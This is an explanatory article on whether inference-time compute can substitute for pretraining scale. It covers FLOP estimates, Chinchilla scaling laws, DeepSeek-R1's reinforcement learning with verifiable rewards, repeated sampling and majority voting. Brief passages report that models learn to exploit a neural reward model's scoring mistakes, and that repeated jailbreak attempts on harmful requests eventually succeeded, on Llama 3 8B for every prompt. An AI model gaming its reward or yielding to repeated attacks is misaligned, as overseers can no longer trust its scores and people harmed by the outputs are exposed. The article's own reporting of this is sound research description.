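# Inference-Time Compute Scaling as a Substitute for Pretraining Scale

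## Training compute and inference compute

Inference-time compute scaling improves an AI system's results by using more computation on each task. The older approach is to use more computation in training. How far inference compute can substitute for training compute matters for the cost of AI. It also matters for safety, because a model whose ability grows with spending on inference is more capable for users who can pay more.

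Large language models read and write tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Their behaviour depends on parameters, numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. Compute is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Training starts with pretraining, usually the stage that uses the most compute, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of data. The resulting model is called the base model. Running the trained model on a task takes further compute, called inference compute or test-time compute.

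### The cost of a token

Two approximations are enough for most calculations of training and inference compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived both in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* from the structure of the transformer, the neural network design behind most large language models. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token.

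Training does the same calculation, called the forward pass, and then a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter to make the correct next token more likely. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, or 4N FLOP per token, so training on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP. Here N is the number of active parameters, meaning those used to process a given token, because some models send each token through only part of the network.

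Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and running the model takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token.

| Activity | Tokens | FLOP | Number that would equal the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Short answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6 billion |
| Long stretch of reasoning | 100,000 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 60 million |
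| Long agent run | 10 million | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 600,000 |

Dividing training compute (6ND) by inference compute per token (2N) gives 3D, so a training run uses as much compute as running the model on three times the number of tokens it trained on, whatever its size. Even a very long task uses a tiny fraction of that, so the compute used on a single task can increase greatly before it approaches the amount needed to train a new model.

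The 2N rule omits the compute a transformer uses to compare each token with the earlier ones in its context, the text it currently has in view. This compute grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues dropped the term because it is small at the 1,024-token contexts they worked with. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and an internal width of 8,192. For a model of that shape, the formula puts the extra compute at about 1% of 2N with 1,000 tokens in view, but at around 107,000 tokens it equals 2N. The 2N rule can therefore be off by a factor of two for long reasoning, though not by a factor of ten.

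### What pretraining buys

Pretraining is meant to reduce the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in training compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, provided the model's size suits the compute budget. A tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, and halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. Although these returns are poor, they are predictable. Some of the trends held as scale increased by a factor of more than ten million, so a developer could use small experiments to forecast the result of a large run before paying for it.

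A budget of 6ND can go on a large model and few tokens, or the reverse. Kaplan and colleagues favoured size: with ten times the compute, make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and came to a different answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

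where E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. To test the result they compared Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with Gopher, an earlier model that had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The two used the same training compute. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and its smaller size also made it cheaper to run.

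Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter became the standard compute-optimal rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the algebra that shows why one ratio can work at many scales. For a fixed product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, as the experiments suggest, the best ratio of D to N hardly changes as the compute budget grows.

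The original fit had a flaw, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that one of the three methods in the 2022 paper implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the other two and with Chinchilla itself. The fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected formula, L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366, brings the ratio back to about 20. It also gives a price for ignoring the rule. Here are three ways of spending the same 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP:

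| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Predicted loss | FLOP per token when run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion | 0.5 trillion | 1.25 | 1.971 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 20 | 1.955 | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 25 billion | 8 trillion | 320 | 1.974 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

These predictions extrapolate well past the models used for the fit, so the third decimal deserves little trust, but the overall pattern is still informative. The small model in the last row has slightly higher loss than the compute-optimal one but takes a quarter as much compute to run. The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A developer who expects heavy use therefore has good reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than the rule prescribes, which is known as overtraining. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*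 (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) lists as examples Meta's Llama-2-7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens (about 290 per parameter), and Google's Gemma-7B, trained on 6 trillion (about 860 per parameter).

### Logarithmic returns

Researchers usually measure the effect of inference compute by scores on a set of tasks. These scores typically rise with the logarithm of spending, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems at $1 per problem, 45% at $10, 60% at $100 and 75% at $1,000, which fits the formula 30 + 15 × log₁₀(dollars per problem). The first 15-point gain costs an extra $9 per problem, the second another $90, and the third another $900.

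Scores that rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in compute form a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, which looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, warns against this reading because brute force typically requires exponentially more compute for constant gains. The line also cannot continue indefinitely, because scores cannot exceed 100%. The full curve is S-shaped and is straight only in the middle, from roughly 20% to 80%.

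OpenAI published a chart of accuracy against inference compute for o1, its first reasoning model (a model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers). Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates from this chart that using 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from around 20% to around 80%. That is about 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, so the chart shows how quickly the score rises with compute but not how much compute each score required.

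With returns like these, a single score is hard to interpret without knowing how much was spent to get it. A capability curve, which plots performance against inference compute, is more informative. A better model may have a steeper curve or a higher ceiling, or it may reach the same scores for less money, which shifts the whole curve to the left. Forethought rates the leftward shift as the least impressive of the three because it cuts an exponential cost only by a constant factor. The shift can still be very valuable to whoever pays for the compute. In the example above, a tenfold fall in price adds 15 points at every budget in the range.

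Pretraining also has steeply diminishing returns. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, each tenfold rise in training compute removes about a third of the loss above the floor E. For the 100-billion-parameter model, that excess loss is 0.138, and it falls to 0.092 after one tenfold rise and 0.061 after another. Both methods therefore need many times more compute for modest gains. They are hard to compare because the pretraining curve measures loss and the inference curve measures tasks solved, and a small fall in loss may change a test score a lot or hardly at all.

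### Paying once and paying every time

The main economic difference is that a developer pays for training once and spreads the cost across all later uses, while inference costs money on every use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) notes that a stronger base model improves answers to all future queries, whereas extra inference compute improves only the current answer. Epoch AI points out that a company cannot spread its inference costs by finding more users, since every new user brings new costs.

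According to Epoch AI's analysis of what it calls the "train once, deploy many" property, developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, while a running copy needs only a few dozen. Once a model is trained, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow.

The number of answers needed therefore determines which route uses less total compute. This example assumes, purely for the arithmetic, that ten times the training compute and ten times as many tokens per answer would equally improve the answers of the earlier model with 100 billion parameters. Under the compute-optimal rule, ten times the training compute means about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the training tokens. Training this larger model takes 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP more than training the original, and a 1,000-token answer from it takes 6.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP.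 A 10,000-token answer from the original model takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The larger model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP less per answer, and this difference adds up to the extra training compute after roughly 8 billion answers.

A service with 100 million users who each ask ten questions a day takes eight days to reach the point where extra training uses less total compute than extra inference. A laboratory with a few thousand hard problems will never reach it. Extra training is therefore better suited to mass-market products, and extra inference to rare, valuable tasks. Users can also adjust inference compute for each question, using little on easy questions and a lot on the few that deserve it.

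AI developers spend heavily on both training and inference. Epoch AI estimates, based on reporting by The Information, that in 2025 Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research and $2.7 billion on compute for inference.

### Thinking time in place of training

From late 2024, larger pretraining runs seemed to bring disappointing gains, while reasoning models such as o1 improved quickly. Some observers began to ask whether more inference compute could replace further pretraining. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers a strong version of this idea, in which base models stay near the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and new abilities come from increasing inference compute. Data from 2026 have since put the pretraining slowdown in doubt.

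The most direct of several ways to use more inference compute is longer reasoning, where the model writes more intermediate text before it answers. The compute required grows at least in proportion to the number of tokens. This is serial scaling, because each step can build on the ones before it, so longer reasoning takes more time and also fills more of the context.

The parallel alternative is to have the model try the same problem k times from the start. This uses k times as much compute as one attempt but need not take longer if enough chips are free. No attempt can use the results of another, and some method is needed to pick the right answer from the k attempts.

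Long agent runs are the third form. Software around the model, known as a scaffold, lets it call tools, read the results and continue, perhaps for hundreds of steps. The results can give the model information that further thought alone might not, such as which tests a program fails. Such runs can use far more tokens than a written answer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt on their main tests, one to three orders of magnitude above the usual limits. No model they tested could fit that much text in its context window, so when the context passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced earlier steps with a summary the model had written.

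## Longer reasoning learned by reinforcement learning

### Why intermediate steps add power

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. Chinchilla has 80 layers, so it can do at most 80 rounds of calculation in sequence per token, however hard the question is. A chain of thought avoids this limit because each token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow. The model can write down an intermediate result and start the next 80 rounds from there.

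Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a model is given a list of a thousand swaps and asked where the ball ends up. To answer immediately, the model has to work out the combined effect of all the swaps within its layers. If it instead writes down the ball's position after each swap, each step needs only the last position and the next swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much such steps can help. They asked which problems a transformer with the best possible parameters could solve as the input length n grows.

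| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only highly parallel problems, which exclude the cups and also checking whether a route joins two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to log n | Little more, and still not the route problem |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can do, which includes the cups |
| Proportional to n² | The route problem as well |
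| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The negative results rest on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. The positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. In the proof, the transformer simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, writing one token per machine step. On an input of length n, a transformer that writes t tokens can do the work of at most roughly t² + n² machine steps, so a short chain of thought cannot replace a very long calculation.

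*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites Li and colleagues' related result that a chain of thought lets a transformer with a constant number of layers solve inherently serial problems that would otherwise need ever more layers. For such problems, longer output replaces a deeper network. But these theorems show only that suitable parameters exist, and training still has to find them.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

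Before reasoning models, users could get a model to write out its steps with a prompt such as "Let's think step by step", and developers could train it on worked solutions written by people. Such solutions are expensive, and a model that imitates them learns only the methods people wrote down. Developers can instead reward correct answers and let the model choose its own steps. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said little about its training except that it used large-scale reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its full training method four months later.

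The recipe is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. For each question, the training went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 separate attempts. It picked each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the attempts differed. The prompt asked for reasoning followed by an answer and gave no advice on how to reason.
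2. A program checked each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or, for code, by running test cases. Correct attempts earned a reward, and so did attempts that kept to the required format. Nothing graded the reasoning itself.
3. The program calculated each attempt's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The program adjusted the parameters to make every token of an attempt with a positive advantage more likely, and every token of an attempt with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

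With G attempts that earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Take a group of four attempts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ignore the format reward. If only the first attempt is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

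| Correct attempts out of four | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 | no signal | no signal |

This method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It uses the group's average reward in place of the second neural network that older methods needed to predict the expected reward. To keep updates small, GRPO clips how much the model gains from moving a probability far from its old value and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a neural network because models learn to exploit a neural network's scoring mistakes during long training runs.

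RLVR depends on pretraining because a model learns nothing from questions it always gets wrong. The base model must therefore succeed at least occasionally before RLVR can improve it. DeepSeek-AI first tried the method on general models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful gain on the AIME competition. As their responses grew longer, these models began to repeat themselves. Models with at least 32 billion parameters did improve, as did a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, which reached 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. What a model learned in pretraining therefore seems to matter at least as much as its size.

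Given a good base model, the extra training was cheap. For R1-Zero, it took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000, not counting the cost of pretraining.

### How the responses grew

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 512 attempts. Its average single-attempt score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty, its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

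Responses lengthened steadily over the same period, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap, and both length and accuracy jumped. Words that suggest checking or reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

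R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the released model, DeepSeek-R1, by adding training on selected examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised the AIME score only slightly, to 79.8%, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work. On problems from China's national mathematics olympiad for high schools, DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.8%, lower than R1-Zero's 88.1%.

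Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that part of the growth in answer length during training can come from the training formula rather than from growing skill. The standard form of GRPO divides each attempt's effect by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, and the model drifts towards long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped growing longer without a loss of accuracy.

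Expressions such as "Aha" and "wait" appeared in the output of DeepSeek's base model before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used them more often, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. The training evidently amplified an existing pattern, but these findings do not show how much of the improvement came from longer output.

### Reading the o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, plotted AIME accuracy against inference compute in one chart and against reinforcement learning compute in another. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so both kinds of compute had diminishing returns.

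GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts raised that to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord warned against taking such lines for steady progress and compared o1's chart with results from brute force. Other researchers had run ordinary models up to thousands of times on the same problem and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. Their curves also looked straight over the same middle range, so the shape of o1's line could not show that its reasoning was better than repeated guessing. Ord suspected that it was, but the published chart offered little evidence either way.

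DeepSeek's figures are good evidence that one long attempt can reach an accuracy that a vote over many short attempts cannot. On competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers hardly improved its score, even though 16 attempts use more tokens than one from R1. On AIME, a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The comparison is imperfect because the two models had different pretraining and a vote discards a correct answer that appears only rarely.

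Ord's other example was ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI's o3, the successor to o1, scored up to 88%, compared with 32% for o1. But o3's cheaper setting used more than ten times the compute of o1's cheapest, and its expensive setting used more than a thousand times as much, at about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the same kind of puzzle. Because the two models never ran at the same cost, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the gain came from the better model and how much from the bigger budget. Forethought suggests plotting the performance of new and old models over overlapping budgets, alongside brute force and human performance.

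### Effort settings

R1 adjusts the length of its reasoning to the problem without being told to. DeepSeek-AI found that it used fewer than 100 tokens for a sum like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for the easier competition problems and over 18,000 for the hardest. However, Guo and colleagues also saw it reason excessively on simple questions.

Developers now also let users choose how much a model reasons. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) describes GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026 in three sizes, each with about five or six effort settings. The Ultra setting uses about as much reasoning as Max but works faster because four subagents, which are further instances of the model, take on parts of the task. Users can therefore run the same trained model at several levels of capability.

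A developer can train such settings by adding a penalty for each token to the reward. During reinforcement learning, the prompt carries a label such as "low" or "high", and the penalty is larger under the low label. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0 before the penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a correct attempt of 12,000 tokens scores 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is worse than the −0.1 for a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens. Training therefore pushes the model to reason briefly, even if it gets some hard questions wrong as a result. With a penalty of 0.01, the same two attempts score 0.88 and −0.01, so training favours the longer, correct one. A cap on tokens is a simpler control, but it can cut the reasoning off before the model reaches an answer.

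The longest thinking times have increased greatly. In the 2026 lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, Noam Brown of OpenAI puts thinking time at seconds for o1, minutes for o3 and hours for OpenAI's International Mathematical Olympiad model. Brown points out that with serial reasoning, delay eventually becomes the bottleneck, however much compute is available.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

The base model may already have been able to solve most of the problems behind the gain from 15.6% to 77.9%, but only in a small share of attempts. If so, pretraining still limits what a reasoning model can do, and RLVR reduces the number of attempts needed to get a correct answer. If RLVR instead creates new abilities, it can replace some of the pretraining that would otherwise be needed to produce them.

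Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR-trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark as attempts increased to tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts.

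A made-up case with two problems shows how the curves can cross. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts but never solves B. Training raises the average score for a single attempt from 6% to 45%, but the trained model can never solve more than one problem. With 14 or more attempts per problem, the base model solves more problems on average than the trained model, and with 256 it almost always solves both.

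A base model given hundreds of attempts could reach some right answers by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing every test. On AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

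The team also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's responses and concluded that the base model could easily have produced them. This is weaker evidence than the pass@k curves because it covers only two AIME problems, with 16 responses from each model. By contrast, training on a stronger model's outputs raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

The result might be different at larger scale. The models tested were small by the standards of leading laboratories, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and interaction over many turns could help models exceed the base model's limit.

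Several later papers dispute the conclusion more than the data. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) accepts that RLVR mainly improves steps the model can already perform, but argues that this is enough to make new problems solvable, because the chances of getting each step right multiply over a long solution. If a solution has 50 steps and the model gets each right 80% of the time, it succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can then solve a problem that was out of reach at any sensible budget, without having learned any new steps. On this account, the two sides disagree largely about what to call an ability, and the higher success rate matters more than the definition to someone with a limited budget.

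*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a more direct challenge. It tracked individual problems through training and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, both in a set similar to the training problems and in a separate benchmark. As training continued, the model became unable to solve other problems it could solve before, which increasingly offset these gains. The paper attributes the falling number of solvable problems to overtraining, and it reports that updating the model only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

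A base model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. If its true success rate is one in 1,000, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in a fresh 256. Some problems would therefore seem newly solvable without any training. The rise above the base model's total is stronger evidence, because chance should not favour either model.

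Studies of the models' internal activity also give mixed evidence. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) looked for features, which are patterns of network activity that go with particular kinds of reasoning. Many already existed in the base model and grew stronger, but 13 had no measurable role in reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed which outputs the model favoured but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. The results are compatible because the second concerns only one narrow kind of representation.

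*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the effect of RLVR depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. RLVR makes success more reliable on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and it may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit. This fits most of the evidence, including DeepSeek's failures with weak base models. Even on the optimistic reading, RLVR somewhat extends the abilities gained in pretraining but does not make pretraining unnecessary.

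RLVR can also reduce what a user gains from further inference compute. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that RLVR helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but rare, because training then reinforces a more common wrong answer. Repeated attempts help most on problems where the correct answer is rare, since they add little when the most common answer is already correct. A developer who looks only at single-attempt scores would miss this loss. The paper proposes a training method that protects these problems, and most of its advantage over ordinary RLVR comes from continuing to solve problems that the base model could already solve.

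## Many attempts and the choice among them

Parallel attempts at a task help only if at least one of them is right and something can pick it out.

### Coverage

Coverage is another name for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.01, 100 attempts give 63% coverage, and reaching 99% takes about 459. If p is ten times smaller, the same coverage takes ten times as many attempts.

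In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts, making up to 10,000 per problem in mathematics and programming and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs and feature requests from software projects.

| Model | Task | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
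| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time solved 43% of issues. Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

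Some of the gain in mathematics may be luck, as with Yue and colleagues' base models. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to school mathematics problems and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, even on problems the model rarely solved. But those solutions came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model than Pythia-160M, and the problems were easier. Repetition also didn't help the Pythia models with competitive programming. They had probably seen little code in training, and none of them solved any of the problems in 10,000 attempts.

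### Why average coverage rises slowly

On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Benchmarks improve much more slowly because they mix tasks of very different difficulty. Take a benchmark with four equal groups of tasks, whose success rates per attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
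| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

Each group goes from mostly unsolved to almost fully solved over about a hundredfold increase in attempts. The average rises only about 24 points per tenfold increase, because one group is nearly solved by the time the next begins to improve. This produces the familiar straight line on a logarithmic axis.

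Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If the density of tasks with success rate p behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, then the negative logarithm of average coverage falls as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts. Once coverage is high, that quantity is close to the share of tasks still unsolved. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts. The team checked the theorem on 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average followed a power law.

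Schaeffer and colleagues found the same law in data on repeated attempts to get several leading models to answer 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt worked on it within the budget, so there were no very hard cases, and the attackers' success rose faster than a power law.

Forecasting coverage therefore requires knowing the spread of difficulty as well as the average. In the table, the average success rate for one attempt is 2.8%. With that figure, the formula for a single task predicts 94% coverage after 100 attempts, more than double the true 43%. Roberts and colleagues avoid this error by fitting a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates.

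Because problems vary in difficulty, repeated attempts also give limited information about a model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, calculated from Brown and colleagues' data that 10,000 attempts at a problem provided about as much information as two independent observations. After the first few attempts, an evaluator learns more by adding problems than by repeating the same ones.

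### Voting

A proof checker can pick out the right attempt automatically, but most tasks have nothing like it. The simplest substitute is majority voting, also called self-consistency, which returns the most common final answer. If a model is right only 30% of the time but its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer still gets the most votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an early success in which voting over 40 attempts raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on the school mathematics set GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

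The number of votes needed depends on the margin between the right answer and the most common wrong one. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that this number can grow as one over the square of the margin, so halving the margin can quadruple the votes needed.

With enough votes, the result settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong, and further attempts don't change it. Bay and Yearick measured this by having a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, attempt each of 500 MATH problems 256 times. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting accuracy reached 45% by about 64 attempts and then stopped improving, while coverage kept rising to 88%. So on 43% of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once but the vote returned a wrong one.

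Another option is best-of-n, which returns the attempt scored highest by a reward model, a neural network trained to judge answers. It did no better in tests by Brown and colleagues. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at MATH problems increased from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The largest gain in accuracy for any of the three selection methods (voting, best-of-n and a vote weighted by reward scores) was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

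When a model's most common answer is wrong, taking a majority vote over more attempts makes the result worse. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority vote over 3 attempts is right 35% of the time, over 11 attempts 25%, and over 101 attempts 2%.

On a benchmark that mixes such questions with easier ones, accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern with GPT-3.5 and analyses a simple case with two possible answers. If the success rate is 90% on half the questions and 40% on the other half, accuracy goes from 65.0% with one attempt to 66.2% with three, then falls to 65.4% with five and about 51% with 101. The paper's formula for the best number of votes gives 2.8 here, so three is the right choice.

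Voting can lower accuracy on most questions even when it raises the average. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) took 64 samples per question from two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Voting raised both models' average accuracy because a few large gains outweighed many losses. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, although voting lowered its expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Llama-3-8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, although voting lowered its expected accuracy on 65.7% of them.

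To remedy this, a user could vote only on the questions where voting helps, but would have trouble identifying them without the answers. Bahuguna tried stopping early when the first eight attempts mostly agreed, which saved compute but did not raise accuracy. Agreement was a poor guide, since in the group of questions where Llama-3-8B's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right only 28.6% of the time.

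Both of those models lacked reasoning training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3 models of two sizes and tested them on five benchmarks. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. Matching errors make it easier for a wrong answer to win the vote. But reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the attempts were right from 37% to 14%, so a wrong answer could win on fewer problems. The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, a vote over eight attempts closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to 100% whether or not the models reasoned. Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations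 of method, model and benchmark.

When stronger reasoning models fail, often none of their attempts is right. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 recent competition problems. A majority vote over 16 attempts was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right in 87.7% of cases. Even a perfect method for choosing among the attempts would therefore have corrected only 43% of the vote's errors.

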